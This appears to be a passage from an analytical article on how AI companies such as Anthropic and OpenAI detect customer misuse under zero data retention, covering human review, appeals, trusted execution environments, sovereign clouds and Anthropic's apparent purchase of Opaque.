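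Human reviewers can also discover a classifier's mistakes. If nobody at Anthropic sees the false alarms, its engineers will find it harder to reduce them, and they will learn even less about the harmful conversations the classifier missed. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argued in August that verifying such systems is harder than building them, and that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

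Customers may need a human reviewer too. OpenAI can use an alert's type and severity to decide whether to act against a customer. The customer can appeal by sharing the conversation, but a hospital may not be allowed to share one that contains a patient's record. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges with these designs.

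US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

For most business customers, Anthropic's compromise seems reasonable, because a business usually knows its own staff and has a reason to stop misuse. It is a poor fit for misuse that could kill many people, because a single dishonest customer could be enough to cause it. For those cases, a TEE could release the flagged text to a small group at Anthropic under conditions the customer approved in advance, with a permanent record of each release. A banking group quoted in Anthropic's announcement says eight of its members helped define when a human may look at the data, but the announcement doesn't list those conditions.

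### Regulated customers, sovereign clouds and rivals

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to solve these problems. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers and spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It doesn't charge for the safeguards, so it presumably expects to recover their cost by selling access to its models.

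The banks mainly demanded control over the data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, described the bank keeping custody "while Anthropic operates the detection", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers can have this arrangement without TEEs, so they may see confidential computing as a useful addition rather than a condition for buying.

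Governments may also want proof that their data stays in the country. Opaque marketed its platform for sovereign clouds, which are groups of data centres that a country keeps under its own laws and control. In the press release carried by ITWeb Africa, it promised "cryptographic proof of data residency". Attestation alone can't prove that data stays in a country, because it doesn't show where a chip is.

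A sovereign cloud would put Anthropic in the same position as its customers. The government wouldn't want Anthropic to read its data, and Anthropic wouldn't want the government to copy Claude's weights. Opaque's technology suits this mutual distrust, but the government could still attack the servers physically, so Anthropic might reasonably decide to offer only its less powerful models there.

Some rivals already sell confidential inference. Cohere's version, Model Vault Encrypted, uses an attestation service run by Intel. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls the service independent, but Intel makes some of the chips the service checks.

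*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Buying Opaque makes a launch by Anthropic somewhat more likely, because it gives the company software and people that such a service would need. Customers that can't wait could run an open-weight model in a TEE instead, though probably not on Opaque's platform.
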